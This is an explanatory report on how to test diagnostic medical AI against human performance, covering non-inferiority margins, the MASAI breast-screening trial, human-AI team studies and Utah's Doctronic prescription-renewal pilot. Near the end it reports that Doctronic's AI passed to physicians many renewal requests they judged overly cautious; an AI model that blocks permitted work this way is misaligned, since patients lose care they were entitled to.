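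That threshold falls if the service can reverse its decision. In three months it would handle about 250 emergencies, of which the AI would miss 25 if the trial was right and 50 if it was not. A service that follows up the callers the AI did not refer could notice the difference. If it then withdrew the AI, there would have been only ten extra misses, so adoption would be worthwhile if the chance of success was above about 14%. A service that had already dismissed its nurses could not withdraw the AI so quickly, and would have better reason to insist on a margin.

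A margin might also push developers to improve their systems sooner. Suppose a version that refers 95% of emergencies will arrive in four years if the service adopts the present AI, which would miss 400 emergencies over that time. If the service waits for the better version instead, the nurses miss 160 a year until it arrives and the new AI misses 50 a year after that. Waiting reduces the four-year total only if it brings the better version in less than about 22 months. If that takes two years, the total is 420.

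Where AI frees staff for other work, patients may not need it to reach even parity with humans. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes that modest accuracy can add value by easing workload, saving resources and expanding access to care. Lenskjold and colleagues also conclude that AI need not have lower error rates than people if it maintains reasonable standards and supports understaffed departments.

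A service can sometimes get part of this benefit without missing more cases. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examines an AI that removes low-risk mammograms from radiologists' workload, with its threshold set so that the AI and radiologists together miss no more cancers than standard practice. If radiologists reading the remaining images find 30% of the cancers there that they would otherwise have missed, the AI can remove about 36% of the workload. If they find 70%, it can remove about 53%. Before relying on such a saving, a service would have to measure how much its radiologists improve when they have fewer images to read.

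## Designing a non-inferiority test of diagnostic AI

Because of sampling error, no trial can prove that an AI is exactly as good as the people it would replace. A trial can show only that the AI is not worse than them by more than a stated amount, the non-inferiority margin. An AI can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than people, whereas many Swedish physicians and members of the public wanted AI to be better than people by some margin.

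Let A be the AI's true sensitivity, H the sensitivity of the human comparator and Δ the margin. The test chooses between two hypotheses:

- Null hypothesis: A − H ≤ −Δ, so the AI is worse by at least the margin.
- Alternative hypothesis: A − H > −Δ, so any shortfall is smaller than the margin.

The null hypothesis in a non-inferiority test is that the AI is worse than doctors by at least a preset margin, and the evaluator accepts the AI only if the data are strong enough to reject it. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming no difference, so a small study can easily end with "no significant difference" between an AI and doctors. For example, if an AI and a group of doctors read separate sets of 50 cancers and each find 80%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −16 to +16 percentage points, so the AI could be much worse. In a non-inferiority test, a lack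 of data counts against the AI, as it should when the evaluator is deciding whether to let it replace someone.

The evaluator calculates the 95% interval for A − H and checks that all of it lies above −Δ. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) recommends the same check for medicines and notes that it limits the chance of wrongly concluding non-inferiority to 2.5%. The table shows how to read invented intervals against a margin of five points.

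| 95% interval for AI minus human sensitivity, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|
| −3 to +3 | Non-inferior |
| +1 to +6 | Non-inferior, and also superior |
| −7 to +2 | Inconclusive |
| −11 to −6 | Inferior by more than the margin |
| −4 to −1 | Non-inferior, but worse |

The last row looks contradictory because the AI is both non-inferior and statistically inferior. YHEC (2021), a health-economics consultancy, advises evaluators to report such a result as statistically inferior, but not by a clinically significant amount. A company could still advertise the AI as "non-inferior to radiologists", even though the trial showed it finds fewer cancers than they do.

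The AI must pass a similar test on specificity, since it could pass the sensitivity test by classifying everyone as sick. In screening, this adds little to the size of the trial because most people screened are healthy.

### Justifying the margin

The European Medicines Agency's older guideline requires clinical and statistical grounds for every non-inferiority margin and offers no rule that covers all situations. In a diagnostic AI programme with 1,000 cancers a year, a five-percentage-point margin on sensitivity accepts up to 50 more missed cancers a year. To justify that margin clinically, whoever proposes it should be able to name what patients get in return, such as shorter waits or radiologists freed for other work.

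Evaluators are tempted to choose a wide margin because it makes the trial cheaper. The number of cancers needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so doubling the margin from five percentage points to ten cuts the number by three quarters. Suppose radiologists find 80% of cancers, an AI finds 75%, and each reads 1,345 cancers. The AI has a 2.5% chance of passing with a margin of five points, but an almost 90% chance with a margin of ten.

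The benefit that patients stand to lose sets a useful limit on the margin. If a second radiologist raises a programme's sensitivity from 70% to 80%, a ten-point margin would allow an AI to replace that radiologist even if the programme lost the whole gain. Drug regulators face the same problem. The European Medicines Agency's draft distinguishes between showing that a new drug is better than a placebo and showing that it keeps enough of the existing drug's effect. The draft calls for the second where a loss of effect could cause serious, long-term or irreversible harm, as a missed cancer can.

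A weak comparator, like a wide margin, lets a less accurate AI pass, and the two effects add up. In the programme just described, an AI with a sensitivity of 68% could pass a test against one radiologist with a five-point margin, even though its sensitivity is 12 points lower than that of the two radiologists who now read each image. If evaluators then used this AI as the comparator for the next one, sensitivity could fall again.

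A poor trial also makes it easier for a weak AI to pass. Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to detect a real difference, and the European Medicines Agency warns that a trial without it makes two treatments look more alike than they are. This raises the chance of a false success in a non-inferiority trial, but not in a superiority trial. Suppose an AI's detection rate is ten percentage points lower than radiologists' for subtle cancers and the same for obvious ones. If only 30% of the cancers in the test are subtle, the overall gap is three points, which a large enough trial would show to be within a five-point margin. Incomplete follow-up can also hide a gap. If investigators trace only half of the missed cancers in each group, they halve the measured difference in miss rates between the groups, though the ratio stays the same.

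The evaluator therefore also needs to check the human group's performance. If the radiologists perform well below their usual standard, the comparison is weaker than planned, and the margin may no longer be appropriate.

### Reader studies with many readers and many cases

Most tests of diagnostic AI begin with a reader study, because stored images are cheap and evaluators can include as many cancers as the archive holds. Usually, many readers each judge the same large set of cases. If the study also tests AI assistance, each reader judges the cases once with it and once without, typically weeks apart so that they forget the images.

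The results depend on which readers and cases the evaluator picked. Suppose ten radiologists each read the same 100 cancers and find 80% of them on average. Treating this as 1,000 independent readings gives a 95% interval of about ±2.5 points, which is far too narrow because several readers tend to miss the same subtle cancer, and a weak reader misses many cancers.

Suppose the readers' true sensitivities have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of eight points, and the share of readers who would find a given cancer has a standard deviation of 25 points. Both figures are invented. The variance of the average is then roughly the sum of a part due to readers, a part due to cases and a small remainder due to chance on each reading:

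0.08²/10 + 0.25²/100 + 0.091/1,000 ≈ 0.00136

With ten readers and 100 cancers, the standard error is about 3.7 points, so the correct interval is about ±7.2 points. Increasing the number of readers to 50 would still leave it at ±5.4, because extra readers don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the sample of cases. With 50 readers and 500 cancers, it shrinks to about ±3.1. If an evaluator ignores the variation among readers, the conclusions apply only to those ten radiologists. Ignoring the variation among cases likewise limits them to those 100 cancers. Statistical methods for multi-reader, multi-case studies estimate both kinds of variation from the data.

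Pairing, in which the AI and the radiologists read the same cases, recovers some of the lost precision. An unusually hard set of cancers lowers both scores, so much of the effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. Only the cases on which the AI and a radiologist disagree help the evaluator determine which is better.

Testing on stored cases has limits besides its effect on readers' behaviour. If an AI flags a tumour that no radiologist noticed, and the patient moved away before it caused symptoms, the study counts a correct finding as a false alarm. Archives may also leave out images that the software cannot process but a clinic would still have to handle. A reader study ends with a mark on an image, so it can't show whether anyone acted on the mark or whether the patient was better off.

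### How many women a randomised trial needs

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to the present arrangement or to one that uses AI, then follows both groups. If the aim is to compare sensitivities, the approximate number of cancers needed in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [A(1 − A) + H(1 − H)] / (A − H + Δ)²

Here z₁ is 1.96, for a 2.5% chance of accepting an AI whose shortfall equals the margin. z₂ is 1.28, for a power of 90%, which is the chance of accepting an AI with the sensitivity the planner assumes. With human sensitivity of 80%, an equally good AI and a margin of five points, n is about 10.5 × 0.32 / 0.0025, or 1,345 cancers. At six cancers per 1,000 women, each group needs about 224,000 women, for a total of 448,000.

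The answer depends heavily on how good the AI really is.

| AI's true sensitivity | Cancers needed per group | Women needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 3,872 | 645,000 |
| 80% | 1,345 | 224,000 |
| 82% | 660 | 110,000 |

An AI two points worse than radiologists is acceptable under this margin, but a trial would need almost 1.3 million women to show that it is. Trials this large seem impractical for each new product, let alone each software update, so evaluators either test an AI they expect to be better than people or accept a wider margin.

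Pairing reduces the number of cancers needed. If the AI and the radiologists read the same cancers and make errors independently, the study needs 1,345 in total instead of 2,690. If they disagree on only 16% of cancers, it needs about 670. An archive can supply that many without new screening, which explains why reader studies are so common. These figures treat the radiologists as a single reader, so a study that samples several readers needs more.

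### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was, to its investigators' knowledge, the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. It compared AI-supported reading with the standard Swedish arrangement, a strong comparator in which two radiologists read every mammogram and the second can see the first one's assessment. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the method and the first results.

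In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists saw the scores and, for scores of 8 or higher, marks on suspicious areas. The investigators told them to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but a radiologist always made the final decision. The trial therefore tested a workflow combining radiologists and software, and did not directly measure how the AI would perform alone.

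The setting was close to normal practice. At four Swedish screening sites, the imaging system automatically assigned women to a group after taking their images, and only 127 of the first 80,160 opted out. The 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. But they knew which group they were reading, which could have affected how carefully they worked.

*Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), a registry entry first posted three days before enrolment began, lists the rate of interval cancers as the trial's main outcome. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. This rate is a better measure than the number of cancers found at screening because it counts the cancers that readers missed and does not reward them for finding harmless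 ones. The trial's success rule allowed at most 20% more interval cancers in the AI group.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results from 105,934 randomised women, 19 of whom were excluded from the analysis.

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
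|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading was non-inferior because the upper bound was below 1.20, the limit set by a 20% margin. It was not shown to be superior on this measure because the interval includes 1, the value for no difference. With a 15% margin, the same data would have been inconclusive.

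Some accounts of the trial blur this. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases" and a 12% fall in interval cancers, from 93 to 82, but chance could easily produce a difference of 11. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

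Lång and colleagues chose the 20% margin by considering both interval cancers and radiologists' workload. It allowed about 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women. They also cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 than single reading. If four in five of those extra cancers would have surfaced within two years without a second reader, losing that reader would add 0.35 interval cancers per 1,000. On this rough estimate, an arrangement could have lost the whole benefit of the second reader and still fallen within the margin. The evidence that this did not happen is the results, which favoured the AI group.

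The trial was also small for its margin. Lång and colleagues expected 100,000 women to give at least 80% power. By the usual approximation, if AI-supported reading had been as good as double reading, it would have passed a trial with about 93 interval cancers in each group only about one time in four. For 80% power, AI-supported reading would have had to reduce interval cancers by nearly a quarter. Low power does not invalidate a pass, since the chance of wrongly accepting an AI at the margin remains 2.5%. But a system as good as two radiologists could easily fail a repeat of the trial.

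The higher sensitivity may partly reflect overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused illness. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the detection rates at screening as 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. Screening therefore found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared in that group afterwards. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers. Apart from chance, the remaining extra cancers could be ones that would have surfaced after the follow-up ended, which screening is meant to find early. They could also be overdiagnosed cancers, which raise measured sensitivity while exposing women to treatment they don't need.

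The first report gives some reason for concern. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists using AI found 60 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, compared with 38 in the other group. They also found more invasive cancers (184 compared with 165). In the final results, the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer that had grown beyond about two centimetres (38 compared with 48), which suggests a real benefit. Gommers and colleagues report these counts descriptively, without testing them statistically. The next screening rounds should help clarify this, because early detection now ought to leave fewer cancers to find later.

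The saving in work is much clearer. In the first 80,000 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the other, a reduction of 44.3%, and the reduction in the full trial was almost the same. Lång and colleagues estimate that this saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, assuming 50 examinations an hour, but they did not measure the time.

Most of this reduction came from examinations with very few cancers. Of the 39,996 women in the AI group at that point, 30,464 had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them. The 2,875 women with a score of 10 had 208 of the 244 cancers found in the group. The software gave no score for 306 examinations, which went through the standard process.

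Under a safety rule set for this first analysis, the investigators could have stopped the trial if AI-supported reading found only three cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual five. The AI group's rate was 6.1. The rule is defensible for stopping a trial early, but it would be far too lax as an acceptance criterion because it would tolerate missing almost two in five of the cancers that screening usually finds.

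Lång and colleagues list several limits. All the reading took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine and one AI system. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone in the AI group. That rule might have slightly favoured the AI group, though it excluded only one of the 16 radiologists. They also collected no data on race or ethnicity. Sánchez points out that none of the published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, and a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) adds that cost-effectiveness is still unknown.

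The software has changed since the trial too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% compared with 45.0%). The update would probably not have made the trial's result worse, but no randomised trial has tested this. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so they can run later versions on them, which is a sensible compromise between repeating the trial and trusting the developer.

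### Other prospective studies

A prospective study can also use pairing. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study in which the AI acted as an independent reader alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. Examinations above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them. The study found that three readers were better than two. Because every woman contributed to both sides of the comparison, this design needs far fewer women than MASAI's.

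However, a paired design can't compare rates of interval cancer, which was MASAI's main outcome. If the AI flags a woman whom both radiologists cleared, and doctors then find and treat her cancer, nobody can observe whether it would have become an interval cancer without the AI. The comparison requires two groups of women, one screened with the AI and one without it.

Non-randomised studies report gains of similar size. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel cites one in which AI-supported reading increased detection by 17% and cut false positives by 32% and reading by 34%, and another in which detection rose by 18%. Even large studies of this kind are weaker evidence than MASAI, because the women or radiologists in the AI group may have differed from the others in ways that affect detection.

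Outside breast screening, the largest body of randomised evidence that Sánchez reviews concerns colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths while a doctor examines the bowel. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors using the software found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the rate rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Both trials showed that doctors do better with the software, so neither needed a non-inferiority margin. But as in MASAI, finding more does not necessarily mean preventing more harm. Neither colonoscopy trial measured bowel cancers or deaths, and in the first, much of the gain was in adenomas of five millimetres or less.

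### Fixed goals for an autonomous system

The trial of the retinopathy software that the FDA authorised in 2018 used fixed goals and no human comparator. Sánchez notes that the software met those goals without a specialist checking its readings at the point of care. Fixed goals made sense for this product because primary care clinics rarely have anyone who can grade retinal images, so there was no obvious on-site comparison group.

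Fixed goals also make trials much smaller. In the breast-screening example, an evaluator could take the radiologists' 80% sensitivity as given, subtract the five-point margin and require the AI's sensitivity to be above 75%. Testing an AI with a true sensitivity of 80% would then take about 670 cancers in one group, instead of 2,690 in two. The trial is smaller because it treats human sensitivity as known and constant. If it happens to include easy cases, on which radiologists would have scored 90%, the AI can meet the goal and still be much worse than they are. Having a group of clinicians read the same cases would reveal this.

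Even a fixed goal can require a large trial if it is close to the system's true performance. The retinopathy trial, which set a goal of 85% sensitivity, included 198 people with the disease. If the software's true sensitivity is 87.2%, a trial would need about 2,400 people with the disease, and therefore about 10,000 participants in total, to have a 90% chance of placing the whole confidence interval above that goal. With a goal of 80%, it would need about 230 people with the disease.

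Where the images already exist, evaluators can combine the two methods at modest cost by setting fixed goals and having several clinicians grade the same patients' images. If the local clinicians perform poorly, a system that only matches them will then fail to meet the goals. The clinicians' scores also show whether the cases were unusually easy.

### What American and European regulators require

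Regulators' detailed guidance on non-inferiority is for medicines. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) covers drugs and biological products, and the European Medicines Agency's new guideline is still a draft. The statistical reasoning also applies to diagnostic AI, but neither document specifies a margin for it.

The FDA's device rules depend on what the software does. For software that diagnoses retinal disease, they require clinical data on sensitivity, specificity and the share of positive and negative results that are correct, with a confidence interval for each. The developer must test the product under the conditions in which clinics will use it, and show how much its performance varies with the operator and the camera. The rules set no minimum score and require no comparison with clinicians. If a later product takes the substantial-equivalence route, its developer compares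 it with other software. For software that marks suspicious areas on an image for a radiologist, the FDA generally expects evidence, usually from reader studies, that radiologists do better with it.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to specify and justify how much clinical evidence their product needs. An independent certification body reviews the evidence for most diagnostic software, and the manufacturer must keep gathering clinical data after the product goes on sale. The regulation sets no sensitivity threshold or non-inferiority margin for diagnostic AI.

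Authorisation in either market therefore doesn't prove that an AI matches the people it would replace. A hospital or screening programme that wants such proof must ask for it when buying the product, and must itself specify the comparator and the non-inferiority margin.

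## Deciding whether to test the AI alone or with its human user

Besides choosing a comparator and a margin, an evaluator needs to decide whether to test the AI alone or together with the person who uses it. MASAI, for example, tested radiologists together with software. Testing the person and the AI separately doesn't show how they would perform together, because people accept some wrong advice, reject some right advice, and may stop examining cases for themselves.

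Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 80% of cases and an AI in 90%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 2% of cases and at least one is right in the other 98%. For the team to be right in 98% of cases, the doctor would have to know which of them is right whenever they disagree, but she has only a recommendation that she can follow or overrule. The table shows what might happen in 1,000 cases, using invented figures.

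| What the doctor does | Right advice she rejects | Wrong advice she corrects | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all advice | 0 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% |
| Overrules often | 90 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 85% |
| Overrules selectively | 20 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 92% |
| Rarely checks, in a hospital where the AI is right only 70% of the time | 0 of 700 | 15 of 300 | 71.5% |

A doctor who can overrule an AI often does better than she would alone but worse than the AI would alone. A team is more accurate than its AI only if the person corrects more errors than she introduces, which becomes harder as the AI improves. An AI that is right in 99% of cases makes ten errors in 1,000. If a doctor corrected four of those errors but also rejected more than four of the 990 correct recommendations, the team would be less accurate than the AI. She might still be worth including if her four corrections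 prevented the most serious harm.

The last row shows over-reliance. The AI performs worse in this hospital than in the one that tested it, but the doctor has become used to agreeing with it, so the team is now less accurate than she would be alone.

### Trials of people using AI

An AI's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to what people achieve with it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Language models working alone from the same descriptions named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. Users often left out important details, and they didn't always adopt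 the models' correct suggestions.

Physicians benefit more from language models than the public does. In a 2025 randomised trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources only. However, their scores did not differ significantly from those of GPT-4 alone, so the trial gives no evidence that the physicians added anything to the model's answers.

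Another 2025 trial, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, tested how wrong AI advice affects physicians' diagnoses. All 44 physicians had taken a course in using AI. One group received sound advice from a language model on six cases, and the other received advice that the researchers had deliberately corrupted in three of the six. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the partly corrupted advice, so the physicians' training did not prevent the drop. Because both groups used AI, the trial measures the harm from bad advice, not whether physicians are better off with AI overall.

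Wrong AI predictions also misled nurses and nursing students. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated, from 0 to 10, how concerned they were about patients under remote monitoring. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance scores by 50% to 60%, but the most inaccurate ones worsened them by more than 100%. Some participants also saw the AI's notes on the patient's data, which should have helped them spot a wrong prediction. The notes had little effect compared with the prediction itself, which appeared as a solid red bar. Evaluators therefore can't assume that an explanation will make users sceptical when the AI is wrong.

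In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, though part of that advantage may have come from the researchers' carefully written prompts.

The broadest evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

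The average combines two opposite results, and the difference matters for acceptance criteria. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both, scoring 0.46 standard deviations above the people alone. When the AI was better, the team scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone. One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, which include most diagnostic work. Results were more promising for tasks that involve creating something, such as writing a text, but these made up only about a tenth of the total.

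The experiments predate most current systems, so the figures don't predict how any particular product will perform. The benchmark is also demanding, because an organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or the AI will be better. Still, an AI that has just passed a human-parity test is likely to be at least as good as its users, and in the experiments, teams with such an AI tended to perform worse than the AI alone.

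### Test the arrangement that will be deployed

The safest rule is to test the arrangement people will use, and to test again whenever the human's role shrinks. If doctors will see the AI's recommendation before deciding, the evaluator should test doctors working that way. If the AI will act alone, a trial in which doctors approved every action is not enough. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly treats a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about the effects of AI in general.

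The configuration includes the users and their working conditions as well as the software. An evaluator should record who the users are, whether they form their own view before seeing the AI's, how long they have for each case, and what share of cases they check. A doctor who has ten minutes per case in a trial but 30 seconds at work has a much smaller part in the decision at work, even if the hospital's written procedure is the same as the trial's.

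The evaluation also needs to specify whether the people in the human baseline use AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that many thresholds for AI capability leave this unclear. If a hospital's doctors already use a language model, the new system would replace that arrangement, and doctors without AI are a weaker comparator.

Finally, the test should include cases in which the AI is wrong. The researchers at Ohio State University recommend measuring how people respond to good, mediocre and poor AI performance. If an AI is wrong in one case in 100, a trial with 200 cases will contain about two errors, far too few to show whether users notice them. Evaluators can add wrong recommendations to stored cases, as Qazi and colleagues did, as long as no real patient's care depends on the answer.

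### Utah's Doctronic pilot

Utah is testing an arrangement in which the human's role is meant to shrink. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic's software would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce called it the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI legally takes part in such decisions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

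A patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs, and the patient answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. The software then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new treatment or change a dose. Its list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances and injections.

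The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, divides the pilot into phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | What this tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | A physician working with the AI |
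| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | The AI acting alone, with a chance to reverse its decisions |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | The AI acting almost alone |

Accounts of the phases of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would be a much larger test. Phase two would be a much weaker test if, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes, it checks only 10% of cases.

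Under the agreement, the reviews should ensure "clinical equivalency" with traditional care, which amounts to a human-parity criterion. The agreement lists how often the AI and physicians concur as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate.

Evidence from before the launch was limited. In its proposal, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug. The gap between the two figures also suggests that many of the differing diagnoses called for the same treatment, or that the study used a loose standard for matching plans.

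### The dispute over the comparator

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal requires a new clinical assessment, because a patient may have developed side effects or no longer need the drug.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician reviewed every renewal. That is a reasonable defence of phase one, provided the reviews are careful, but it can't justify phase three, in which physicians would review at most one renewal in ten, and only after the patient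 could collect the drug.

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy defended the pilot in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) by comparing it with ordinary practice. Critics wanted the AI to have each patient's full medical record. The office replied that many renewals already happen without one. Doctors covering for colleagues approve requests from a queue with limited review, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can provide an emergency refill using only the pharmacy's own file. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, but not require either.

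The board was therefore comparing the AI with a physician who reassesses each patient, while the policy office was comparing it with renewals as they often happen. The office's comparator is more realistic, and the 22.1% of Utah adults who, according to the memorandum, have no primary care provider might otherwise get no renewal at all. But the memorandum compares the information available through each route, not the resulting harm. It cites no rate of serious error for ordinary renewals, so there is no baseline for showing parity.

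The memorandum also acknowledges that its comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist talks to the patient in person, and an emergency doctor can examine them. An up-to-date record matters most in long-term treatment, since the right dose can depend on changes in kidney function or blood pressure.

### What the 91% and the 97% measure

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the remaining 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

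A second physician then looked at those doubtful cases. Press accounts also give a figure of 97%, which Fierce Healthcare explains is the share of cases in which either physician found renewal appropriate. This count is generous because the second physician could turn a doubt into an approval but did not review the first physician's approvals. If the second physician had reviewed every recommendation and been exactly as strict as the first, both would have approved only about 85%.

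Converting the percentages into cases gives the following picture for every 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agrees | 655 |
| Renew | First wants more information, second approves | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approves | 22 |
| Pass to a physician | Appropriate | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Overly cautious | 87 |

The 22 renewals that neither physician approved may not be errors, because more information might have shown that they were fine. In phase one, a physician could get that information before the renewal went ahead. If physicians reviewed 10% of renewals in phase three, they would see about two of the 22, and the other 20 or so would go ahead without review.

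The AI's behavior may also change after these five months. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, because physicians thought many of the escalations were too cautious. The policy office said it was not rushing to reduce that caution. If Doctronic makes the change, the AI will decide cases it used to escalate, and the 91% figure will no longer apply.

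### Why agreement with a physician is not safety

Two decision-makers can agree and both be wrong. The Utah physicians judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. Suppose a hospital stopped a patient's blood-pressure drug last month because it was damaging her kidneys, but the pharmacy record still lists it and she forgets to mention the change. The AI recommends renewal and the physician approves it. The case counts as agreement even though the patient goes back on a drug that harms her.

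Agreement can also be high because most requests are harmless. If physicians approve 95% of renewals, software that approved every renewal would agree with them 95% of the time but catch none of the dangerous ones. Passing difficult cases to a physician also raises agreement on the cases that remain. That may be good design, but it makes the agreement rate hard to compare with other systems' rates.

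The reviewers were not independent either, because they were Doctronic's own physicians. If they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, it may have influenced them. The American College of Physicians (2026) raised this risk, called automation bias, in a June letter to the licensing board. The College argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently, and urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there is independently validated evidence of safety and effectiveness. It also asked evaluators to check whether the system misses significant problems, contributes to medication errors, or wrongly approves or denies renewals.

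A physician's disagreement with the AI does not prove that the AI was wrong. The second physician agreed with the AI in about two thirds of the cases the first had questioned. Physicians evidently differ about when a renewal needs more information, so no AI could agree with all of them.

Judging safety requires evidence about what happens to patients, and phase one can supply very little. By the rule of three, 250 cases without a serious error rule out only serious-error rates above about 1.2%. Those 250 patients are also spread across some 190 drugs, which is little more than one patient per drug unless many of them renew several. If the next 1,000 patients also had no serious errors, the limit would still be 0.24%. And because physicians approved every phase-one renewal in advance, a record without serious errors would be evidence about the physicians and the AI together.

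These limits also depend on somebody noticing a serious error. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and that the risk in cases of disagreement was minor to moderate at most. This is only partly reassuring, because the contract requires Doctronic to report harm it becomes aware of, and a patient who bleeds while taking a blood thinner may go to a hospital that does not know who renewed the prescription.

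Random samples in phase three would miss many rare errors too. If the AI issues 10,000 renewals in a month and ten of them contain a serious error, a random 5% sample has a 60% chance of including none of the ten. For a 10% sample, the chance is 35%. When the sample does include an error, the physician reviewing it still has to recognise it.

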